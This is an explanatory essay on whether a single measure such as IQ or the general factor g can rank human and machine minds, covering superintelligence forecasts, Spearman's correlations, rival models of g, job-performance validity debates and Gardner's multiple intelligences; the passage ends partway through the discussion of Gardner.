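# Can one measure capture human intelligence, and is wisdom something else?

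## The claim that one measure can rank all minds

Intelligence usually means a group of mental abilities, including learning, reasoning, planning and solving unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s. In both fields, and in ordinary conversation, people call one person or machine more intelligent than another. They disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity, as height is.

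The *single-scale view* is that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Few people argue for it at length. It is mostly a background assumption in predictions that machines will overtake us. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call it the linear model and reject it. In its usual form, as they describe it, "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, perhaps very well, is at the bottom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can handle a wide range of tasks, is at about the human level, and superintelligence is above that.

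Critics of the view argue that human capacities are too many and too varied for any one measure to capture. They also argue that wisdom is different from intelligence, and that a machine could lack it however intelligent it became.

### The scale in predictions about machines

Talk of machines out-thinking people is nearly as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do", and that humans would then feel greatly humbled even if they could still switch it off.

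In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would surpass every human designer. If humans could build the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine should be able to build a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

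Chilson and Schwitzgebel take the standard modern definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as a mind of any kind whose abilities go far beyond human ones "in virtually all domains of interest".

Good's machine has to surpass people at all intellectual activities, taken one by one, and Bostrom's has to do so in virtually all domains, which leaves room for a few exceptions. Neither definition includes a score. A machine that is better at everything ranks first however the results are added up, just as an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon wins under any points table. The choice of table matters only when different athletes win different events.

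Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), confirms that he judged superintelligence field by field. He refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. On a total score, the community's strength in physics and medicine might well have made up for that weakness.

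Writers use a single scale when they describe the path to superintelligence. Bostrom pictures machine intelligence as a train that will probably rush straight through "Humanville Station". In another passage of his book, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, AI starts far below the human baseline, reaches rough parity with it, later equals the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally goes far beyond that. A machine at parity would presumably do some things better than people and others worse. Calling it equal to us requires weighing its strengths against its weaknesses, and the definition of superintelligence contains no rule for doing so.

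Graphs of runaway growth depend even more on the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. If intelligence has no linear order, it can't be plotted on an axis, so whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

Bostrom does not hold a crude version of the single-line view. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, summarises one chapter as allowing that AI agents might have very different profiles of skill. The notes also include an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis about what distance along the line means. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligent machine and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Most people consider elephants much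 cleverer than mice, but elephants have not gained control of the world through their intelligence.

Chess programs showed early on that a machine can excel at one intellectual task without having other abilities. Bostrom recalls that in the late 1950s several experts thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was reasonable at the time, since playing like a grandmaster seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. But a special-purpose algorithm on a fast computer was enough, and the resulting programs could only play chess. People who use the single scale still place such programs below humans, because they count breadth as well as peak performance. The critics say nobody can settle how much a lack of breadth should count against a superhuman peak.

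### From test scores to a single number

Psychologists begin with a *test battery*, a set of different mental tests that they give to the same people. It might include vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for strings of digits, and puzzles that involve mentally rotating a shape. They can then check whether people who do well on one test tend to do well on another.

*Correlation* is the number that expresses this tendency. To calculate it, one restates each score as a distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). One then multiplies each person's two restated scores together and averages the products over the group:

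correlation = average of (distance on test A × distance on test B)

A person who scores above average on both tests, or below average on both, adds a positive product. Someone above average on one and below average on the other adds a negative product. The correlation lies between −1 and +1. At +1, the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line. At 0, high scores on one test go with neither high nor low scores on the other, on average. At 0.5, the scores are related, but only loosely. If they follow the usual bell curve, someone in the upper half on one test has a two-in-three chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with one in two if the tests were unrelated.

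An *intelligence quotient* (IQ) combines the results of a battery of tests into one number. Test makers first try the battery on a large sample of people and then, on most modern tests, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 scored higher than about 84% of people the same age, and someone with an IQ of 130 scored higher than about 98%. So an IQ is a rank within a human population, though it looks like a quantity.

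An IQ score reflects a person's rank within a sample, so "twice as intelligent" has no defined meaning. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70 only because the test makers chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, and the first would seem more than two and a half times as intelligent as the second, though neither had changed. Similarly, a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10. A prediction that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent than humans therefore cannot be a prediction about IQ. Once a machine outscores every person in the sample, there are also no higher human ranks left to assign it.

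AI researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks, to score and compare systems. They usually report the share of tasks solved, which doesn't require a human population for comparison. A system that scores 80% has solved twice as many tasks as one that scores 40%, but it may not be twice as able, since the remaining tasks may be much harder. Two systems with the same score can also have succeeded at very different tasks. Bostrom describes a crossword program called Dr. Fill, which scored in the top quarter of an otherwise human American tournament in 2012. It perfectly solved the puzzle that people rated hardest, but did badly on a couple that involved spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally.

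Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but think this obviously does not establish human-level general intelligence. In people, skill at the puzzles in these tests may correlate with a wider set of capacities, which is why the puzzles are worth setting. But the evidence for that correlation comes only from humans, so researchers have to study machines to find out whether it holds for them too.

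### What it would take to exhaust intelligence

Critics of IQ often say that no single measure exhausts human intelligence. That sentence can deny any of three claims about a measure:

- that it ranks people usefully;
- that it summarises most of the differences between them;
- that it contains everything worth calling intelligence.

Two people can both have an IQ of 115 even though one is a gifted mechanic who can tell from the sound of an engine which part is failing, and the other is a gifted translator who can make a Russian joke funny in English. A college that knew only their scores might rightly expect both to find its courses easier than most people would, so IQ may well rank people usefully. But if diagnosing an engine and translating a joke take intelligence, IQ does not capture all of it, because these two people differ enormously in both skills and have the same score.

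How much of the difference between people a single measure summarises is a matter of degree. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation. A test that correlated 0.5 with job performance would be useful to an employer with hundreds of applicants and little else to go on, although three quarters of the variation in performance would be unrelated to the score. How much the tests in a real battery have in common has to be measured, and psychologists summarise it with a statistic called the *general factor*, or *g*.

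People arguing about intelligence testing often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Showing that scores predict success at school doesn't establish that intelligence is one thing, as some defenders of the tests conclude. Nor does the example of the mechanic establish that the scores are worthless, as some critics conclude.

### Two objections to the claim that machines will surpass us

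The *argument from many capacities* runs:

1. Human intelligence consists of many capacities of different kinds, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another.
2. No single measure contains all of these capacities, and no neutral rule fixes how much each should count towards a total.
3. To say that machines will be more intelligent than humans is to place both on a single measure.
4. So the claim that machines will be more intelligent than humans has no definite meaning.

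Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a thought experiment to argue that there is no neutral rule for combining mental abilities into one measure. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, weights each one, and combines a system's scores into a single intelligence level. The system might score 3.56, but another, about equally plausible set of weights would give a very different figure. The list is open to the same objection, since people would tend to include tasks people are good at and leave out others, such as sensing electrical fields in water.

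That is a good case against any precise total. It is weaker against the definitions of Good and Bostrom, which compare machines with humans activity by activity or domain by domain and so do not obviously need a total. Against these definitions, the critics also need it to be true that no machine will surpass humans at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this, arguing that people will probably keep some strengths that machines cannot match as long as machines are built so differently from us. Unlike the point about weights, which is a matter of principle, this is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong as machines improve.

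The *argument from wisdom*, of which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early version in the 1970s, runs:

1. Wisdom is distinct from intelligence: a person can have a great deal of intelligence and little wisdom.
2. So an increase in intelligence need not bring an increase in wisdom.
3. What is growing in machines is intelligence.
4. So machines could become far more intelligent than humans without becoming as wise, and it does not follow that they will surpass us in everything that matters.

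One way to resist is to count wisdom as part of intelligence. Bostrom did so in 1998, when he defined a superintelligence as something much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay written before his book of the same title, he again used "intelligence" for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including wisdom. In this sense, an unwise superintelligence is a contradiction in terms. But anyone who predicts superintelligence in this sense has to show that machines will acquire wisdom along with everything else, and machines' progress at mathematics or programming is evidence of that only if wisdom tends to come with such skills.

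The argument from many capacities and the argument from wisdom are independent. Intelligence might have a single dimension, and wisdom could still be a separate quality. Or intelligence might be many capacities, including wisdom, in which case the first argument would keep its main premise and the second would lose its own. A finding that scores on all mental tests rise and fall together would count against the first premise of the argument from many capacities, at least if that premise means that the capacities vary separately. The finding would not affect the argument from wisdom unless the tests included one for wisdom.

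## The general factor in human test scores

People who know many words also tend to do better than average at arithmetic, at remembering strings of digits and at rotating shapes in their heads. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes it as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures. Psychologists compute the general factor, g, from these correlations.

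Few people dispute that the correlations exist. Psychologists disagree about what produces them, and about how much of human ability g leaves out.

### Spearman's table

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in 1904, after studying small groups of schoolchildren. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he took the boys' examination results in four subjects, adjusted them for age, and added a ranking of their musical ability. He also tested their hearing by playing pairs of tones and having each boy write down which tone was higher. For the boys who took music lessons, 22 in all, he found these correlations:

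| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Classics has the highest correlations with the other subjects and music has the lowest. With one exception, no correlation is larger than the one to its left or the one above it. Spearman called this order a hierarchy and thought it far too regular to be chance.

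A single common factor would produce such an order. Suppose that each boy's result in a subject depends partly on one general ability and otherwise only on things peculiar to that subject. Two subjects then correlate only because both depend on the general ability, and the size of the correlation follows a simple rule:

correlation of A and B = (loading of A) × (loading of B)

A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general factor. doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics*, an encyclopedia article, gives loadings for these data from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music. The product of those two loadings is 0.62, close to the observed correlation of 0.63 between classics and music.

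The rule also implies that the correlation of classics with any third subject should exceed that of English by the same ratio. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music, which is a fairly good fit for 22 boys. In 1904 Spearman argued from the order of the correlations, and the exact rule came later.

His other argument dealt with measurement error. A noisy test correlates less with everything than a precise one would, so raw correlations understate the real relationship. At a village school in Berkshire, Spearman collected three rankings of 24 children's intelligence. One came from their teacher, and the other two came from the two oldest children, whom he asked about their schoolmates' "sharpness and common sense out of school". He also tested the children's ability to tell apart similar tones, weights and shades. The rankings of intelligence correlated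 0.55 with one another on average, the sensory tests correlated 0.25 with one another, and rankings and sensory tests correlated 0.38. To remove the noise, he divided the last number by the square root of the product of the other two:

0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that the factor shared by the rankings of intelligence was the same one shared by the sensory tests. A sample of 24 children is small for so broad a conclusion, and he wrote that the principle needed much wider confirmation.

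But he found that the general factor did not explain the whole correlation between closely related subjects, such as Latin grammar and Latin translation. Pupils who were good at one were good at the other partly because both involved Latin.

### Computing g

Psychologists now use computers to extract g from much larger batteries of tests. One common method is *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation.

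Suppose a battery has six tests, and every pair correlates at 0.4. With scores in standard deviations from the average, each test has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so the total variance is 6. Because the tests are all alike here, the best weights are equal.

To get the variance of the plain sum of the six scores, one adds the six variances and then the correlations, counting each of the 15 pairs twice: 6 + 30 × 0.4 = 18. Equal weights whose squares add up to 1 are 1/√6 each, and they divide this variance by 6, which leaves 3. Statisticians call this number the component's *eigenvalue*. When all the correlations are equal there is a shortcut:

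eigenvalue = 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3

So the first principal component has 3 of the 6 units of variance, or half. Each test correlates about 0.71 with it.

The other half of the variance consists of differences between people that don't show up in their total scores. One person might score one standard deviation above average on all six tests, while another scores three standard deviations above average on two tests and exactly average on the other four. Both would have the same total and so the same score on g, about 121 on the IQ scale, even though their abilities clearly differ. Some of this remaining variance reflects real skill at particular kinds of task, and some is error from things like a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep.

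Half slightly overstates g's share, because a sum of six scores includes some of what is peculiar to each test as well as what the tests have in common. *Factor analysis*, a related method that counts only the common part, would yield 40% in this example. The results of the two methods get closer as more tests are added.

In real test batteries, according to Krakauer, the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. That leaves enough variance for many people to be good at one thing and poor at another. If two tests correlate at 0.4 and the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one in five people who score two standard deviations above average on one test (better than about 98% of the population) will score below average on the other.

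The positive manifold bears on the first premise of the argument from many capacities, that a person can be strong in one capacity and weak in another. It shows that capacities are correlated, but not that the correlation is perfect. The premise requires only that a person's strength often differs from one capacity to another.

### Carroll's hierarchy and the agreement between batteries

Spearman's Latin exercises were an early sign that some tests share more than g. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits. The middle level has a small number of broad abilities, each summarising a group of narrow ones that correlate especially strongly. The top level is g, which summarises what the broad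 abilities share.

Two of the broad abilities come up often in the literature. *Fluid intelligence* is reasoning about new problems, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar sequence. *Crystallized intelligence* is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary.

The general factor, g, seems to depend very little on which tests a psychologist chooses. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked whether batteries with different mixes of tasks, such as many verbal puzzles or many spatial ones, produce different general factors. The participants were 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart, together with their spouses and relatives. They took 42 tests from three batteries, which different research groups had designed with different ideas about what to measure. No task appeared in more than one battery. Johnson and colleagues calculated a general factor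 for each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), replicated the result with five batteries.

These are correlations between factors, after the statistical model has removed error and the peculiarities of individual tests. Actual IQ scores from two short tests agree less well. But the result is strong evidence that g is not an accident of test selection, at least among batteries that try to cover a wide range of tasks. Critics such as Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg can accept this result and still argue that standard batteries omit whole kinds of ability.

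Johnson and colleagues also reported each test's loading on g, which measures how closely the test is related to g. Vocabulary tests had loadings above 0.8. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles that many people regard as the purest test of g, had a loading of only 0.67, though participants took a slightly modified version. A test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31.

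They estimated that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warned against treating the rest as noise. For example, people who did better on the number tests in one battery than their g would predict tended to do the same on number tests in another. Psychologists can therefore measure those other abilities about as reliably as they measure g.

### What g predicts

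School results are most closely related to g. Ian Deary and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from tests at age 11 correlated 0.81 with a general factor from their national examinations at 16. The link varied by subject, with g accounting for about 59% of the variation in mathematics results and 18% in art and design.

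In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known estimate of the average correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance, 0.51. Studies usually measure job performance through supervisors' ratings. For decades, this correlation made ability tests look like one of the best ways to choose employees.

The observed correlations are much lower, and 0.51 is the result of two corrections. One allows for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. The other, which has caused most of the problems, allows for *range restriction*. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, the scores of the people it hires differ little. They therefore can't predict much about job performance within that group, even if they would have predicted a great deal among all the applicants. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would have been in the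 full group.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that their field, themselves included, had been making this adjustment wrongly for decades. Researchers had taken the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants, where it can be large. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on test scores alone, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants, and researchers have to multiply the correlation by about 1.67.

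But some 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually hired them on some other basis, such as an interview. If that basis correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, as is typical, hiring barely narrows the range of test scores. The standard deviation among those hired stays at 90% or more of the applicants' unless the employer accepts fewer than about one applicant in ten. Applying the large adjustment to these studies therefore inflates the result.

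*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, puts the estimate at 0.31 without the overcorrection. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had a higher estimate than ability tests, at 0.42. The studies behind the old figure were also at least fifty years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, a meta-analysis of studies from this century with 40,740 participants, gives 0.22.

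Assuming a bell curve, a person in the upper half for ability has about a 67% chance of also being in the upper half for job performance if the correlation is 0.51, 60% if it is 0.31, and 57% if it is 0.22.

The older figure still has defenders. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors' ratings reflect office politics and how much of the work a supervisor sees, so a weak correlation with ratings may not mean a weak correlation with competence. They point to hands-on tests, in which workers perform set tasks under observation. In one collection of older studies, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The gap was bigger in a large study of American soldiers, where ability correlated 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers. However,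 the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

Cucina and Hayes also find the trend hard to believe. Jobs have become more complex since the 1970s, and ability has always predicted performance better in complex jobs, so the correlation should have risen. One possible explanation the Sackett team reports is that manufacturing has shrunk and employers now count teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning, as part of performance.

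Some critics argue that hiring can narrow the range of scores considerably even in studies of existing employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that ability has long had a reputation as one of the most important predictors, so it is less safe to assume that employers had ignored it. Sackett and colleagues accept that this is possible, but the effect would be large only if the employer's hiring method correlated above 0.7 with the ability test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study met these conditions. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when several of the critics co-wrote a new article, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

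The statistical criticism looks sound, and 0.51 is probably too high for supervisors' ratings. The defenders have a good case that g is more closely related to whether people *can* do a task than to how their boss rates them over a year. Either way, g is of some use because it ranks people better than chance, often with a test that takes less than an hour. But even the soldiers' 0.65, the most favourable of these figures, leaves more than half of the variation in performance unexplained.

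### Whether g is a cause

So far, g has been a summary of scores. Many psychologists have also believed that it is a single ability in the mind or brain that varies between people and causes their scores to correlate. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman thought of it as "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, a prominent later defender of g, suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing. Krakauer calls the summary "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g", and treats the first as a statistical regularity and the second as a theoretical possibility.

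Many prices rise together, and a consumer price index summarises them well, but the index does not cause the price of bread to rise. If g is like the index, it is still informative and employers can still use it, but it would be a mistake to say that someone solved a puzzle *because of* their g.

If one ability affects performance on every test, the scores will correlate. But correlated scores do not prove that such an ability exists, because other arrangements also produce a positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively with each other. Spearman partly allowed for this in 1904, when he attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

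### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a hierarchy like Spearman's can appear without any general ability. He threw dice to create artificial test scores with no single factor common to all of them, and their correlations formed the same kind of hierarchy.

A simple version of his idea is a mind that contains 1,000 small processes. People differ in how good they are at each, and being good at one goes with neither strength nor weakness in any other. Each test draws on a random half of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in that half. Any two tests then use 500 processes each and have about 250 in common. The correlation between them is the shared number divided by the number each test uses:

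250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

For six such tests, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so it accounts for 58% of the variance, which is within the usual human range. But only about 16 of the 1,000 processes would be involved in all six tests, and in a battery of twenty tests there would probably be none. The "general factor" in this model is approximately a person's total over all 1,000 processes.

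Some tests may draw on more processes than others. If one test uses a random share *p* of all the processes and another uses a random share *q*, their correlation is √p × √q. This is a product of two loadings, as in a theory with a single general ability, so Spearman's table cannot be used to decide between the two theories. On Thomson's reading, the order of the table, from classics first to music last, reflects how many processes each test uses.

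The agreement between test batteries doesn't settle the question either, because two large batteries that sample the same pool of processes will both yield a factor close to the total of the pool. Their general factors should therefore correlate almost perfectly, as Johnson and colleagues found.

The weakness of Thomson's model is that nobody has listed the processes or shown that tests draw on them at random. Someone who can choose how many processes each pair of tests shares can reproduce almost any table of positive correlations. The model shows that a general ability is not needed to explain these correlations, but it provides little evidence about what the mind contains.

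### Mutualism

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). In their view, abilities that start out unrelated come to correlate because improving one helps improve the others. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what teachers say about arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They called the model *mutualism* and borrowed its mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence.

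In words, an ability grows at its own pace, more slowly as it approaches a limit, and gets an extra push from each of the other abilities. In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here:

- xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing;
- aᵢ is its growth rate;
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which depends on genes and surroundings;
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities.

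Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So an adult's level in each ability is that ability's own limit plus the boost it got from the others. If there are only two abilities, with limits K₁ and K₂, and each raises the other with a strength of 0.2, the first ends up at (K₁ + 0.2K₂) ÷ 0.96 and the second at (K₂ + 0.2K₁) ÷ 0.96. Each level therefore depends partly on the other ability's limit. If the two limits vary equally across people and are uncorrelated, the adult levels correlate at 0.4 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.38, even though the model includes no general ability.

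Unlike Thomson's model, mutualism makes predictions about how individuals develop. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested one of these in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (2017) by assessing 785 adolescents and young adults twice. As mutualism predicts, participants who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The study covered only two abilities over a fairly short period, so it does not show that mutual help between abilities produces the whole positive manifold.

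### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), kept Thomson's idea of overlapping processes but dropped the assumption that the overlap is random. They distinguished processes that serve one kind of task, such as handling words or picturing shapes, from *executive processes*, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, which serve many kinds. Almost every test needs some executive processes, so these overlap much more than the rest.

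Kovacs and Conway also think that executive processes act as a bottleneck. In Thomson's model the contributions add up, so strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. In their model the main contributions multiply. Suppose someone gets the executive part of a shape puzzle right 50% of the time and the spatial part right 90% of the time. That person solves 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of such puzzles. Perfect spatial skill would raise the figure only to 50%, while raising the executive part to 90% would bring it to 81%.

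In this theory, scores on very different tests correlate because the same few bottlenecks hold people back on them. This would help explain why tests of fluid reasoning, which rely heavily on attention and memory, tend to be closely related to g. g would then be a result of this overlap and would cause nothing, much as a price index does not cause prices.

A defender of g might answer that Kovacs and Conway concede most of the point. If a handful of executive processes limit performance on nearly everything, they are close to what people meant by general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway would insist that there are several of these processes and that different tests need different ones. How far the two positions differ depends on whether a person can be strong in some executive processes and weak in others, and psychologists still disagree about how distinct those processes are.

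### Gould's charge and the defenders' replies

The best-known attack on g as a cause came from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of *reification*, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He pointed out that any set of correlated measurements yields a principal component. His age, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all risen over the same years, so they would produce a strong first component, but nobody would conclude that they had a single cause.

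Gould also argued that the mathematics does not require g. In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had analysed similar data into several separate factors, such as verbal ability and spatial ability, with no general factor above them. Both descriptions fit the correlations equally well. The usual reply is that people's scores on the separate factors also correlate, so a general factor reappears one level up, as in Carroll's hierarchy. This supports g as a summary of the scores, but it does not settle what causes the correlations.

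Defenders of g reply that, unlike Gould's turtle, it is related to biology. Haworth et al. (2009) note that dozens of family, twin and adoption studies have found g to be substantially heritable, meaning that a considerable part of the differences in g between people in a population is associated with differences in their genes. A number with no basis in reality would be unlikely to run in families this way.

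Brain measurements give weaker support for g. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 8,000 people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. The link is real but small, accounting for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Other researchers have linked g to a network of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and towards the top of the brain. Such a network is consistent with a single general ability, but at least as consistent with a set of overlapping processes.

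The scores are also stable for most of a lifetime. In 1932 almost every 11-year-old in Scotland sat the same intelligence test. Deary and colleagues gave it again to 101 of them at age 77, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63.

These replies rebut the claim that g is meaningless, but they do much less to show that it is a single cause, because we would expect the same findings if g were a summary of many processes. If a thousand separate processes are heritable and stable, their total is too. Twin studies have also found that many of the same genes influence different abilities, but Thomson's model and the mutualism model can both explain this without a single cause. In Thomson's model, a gene that affects one process affects every test that uses it. In the mutualism model, a gene that improves vocabulary eventually improves reasoning too.

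Experiments could provide better evidence about whether g is a cause of test scores or a summary of them. If a treatment acted on one identifiable feature of the brain and then raised scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on g, that would favour a cause. A summary would be more likely if treatments usually improved only some abilities. The positive manifold is among the best-established findings in psychology, and a single ability behind it is currently one of several explanations that fit.

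### Abilities that nearly everyone has

Whether g is a cause or a summary, it describes differences between people. If everyone gets the same score on a test, its correlation with other tests can't be calculated, because the formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero. Researchers have also begun to compute general factors for AI models, and Krakauer points out that a benchmark is useless for factor analysis once all the leading models score near the top.

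The same applies to much of what people can do. If a thousand adults were asked to point to the dog in a photograph, or to say whether a cup is on or under a table, almost all would answer correctly. Test makers leave such questions out of adult batteries because they don't help to rank anyone. Spearman could include hearing in his table only by choosing tones so close in pitch that some of the boys confused them. All the boys could hear well enough to follow their lessons, but that ability didn't affect the results.

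Seeing, speaking, recognising faces and following a conversation therefore contribute little to g, even though they are difficult and important. Vision occupies a large part of the human brain, and losing the ability to understand speech would harm a person more than dropping twenty points on a vocabulary test.

For the same reason, g does not measure what people can do in absolute terms. If a drug raised everyone's score on every test by the same amount, people would remember more and solve harder problems, but each person's distance from the average would stay the same, and so would every correlation and every score on g. A comparison between humans and some other kind of mind would have to count the abilities that humans share, and g does not indicate how much weight to give them.

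## Human capacities that may lie outside the general factor

Standard intelligence tests do not include tasks such as playing the violin, calming an angry customer or fairly judging an argument one dislikes. Psychologists have proposed that abilities like these lie outside g, and some have called them separate intelligences. Researchers check such a claim by testing a group of people on both the ability and a standard battery, then seeing how closely the results are related.

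A capacity can lie outside g in two senses. It is *uncorrelated* with g if people with high g are, on average, no better at it than people with low g. It is *irreducible* to g if it correlates with g but people with the same g still differ in it, and not just because of measurement error. Weight is irreducible to height in this sense, because tall people tend to be heavier but people of the same height still differ in weight.

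Suppose a test correlates 0.5 with g, and 20% of the variation in its scores is error. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, so the variation divides up like this:

25% (goes with g) + 20% (error) + 55% (reliable, but separate from g) = 100%

Some of the 55% may only be skill at one kind of question. If it reflects a wider capacity, it should also show up in other tests of that capacity or help predict something outside testing.

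Irreducible capacities are enough to support the first premise of the argument from many capacities, since people can still be strong in one and weak in another. But many critics of IQ have made the stronger claim that the capacities are independent of one another, and most of the controversy has been about that claim.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have seven intelligences, and he later added an eighth. The eight are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (controlling one's body and handling objects), interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising and classifying plants, animals and other things in nature). Gardner and Moran describe them as relatively independent of one another in *The Science of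 Multiple Intelligences Theory* (2006).

Gardner started from eight criteria rather than test scores, and accepted a candidate ability if it met most of them. Brain damage should be able to destroy or spare the ability independently of others. There should be prodigies, or people who excel at it despite severe disabilities. It should have its own core operations (such as sensitivity to pitch in music), a distinctive path from novice to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. People should be able to express it in symbols, as composers do in musical notation. The last two criteria are support from laboratory experiments and from psychological tests.

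Music does well on the first criterion. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin lost most of his ability to speak and understand speech after strokes, but went on composing. Cases like his are good evidence that music and language rely on partly different brain systems, but much weaker evidence that musical and linguistic ability vary independently between people. Similarly, a person can lose one hand and keep full use of the other, even though people with a strong left hand nearly always have a strong right one.

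In *Beyond g*, Beth Visser tested whether the eight intelligences vary independently. She gave 200 people two tests of each intelligence and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. All the tests of purely cognitive abilities correlated with general ability. The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not. The tests most closely related to g were a mathematical reasoning test and, more surprisingly, a naturalistic classification task.

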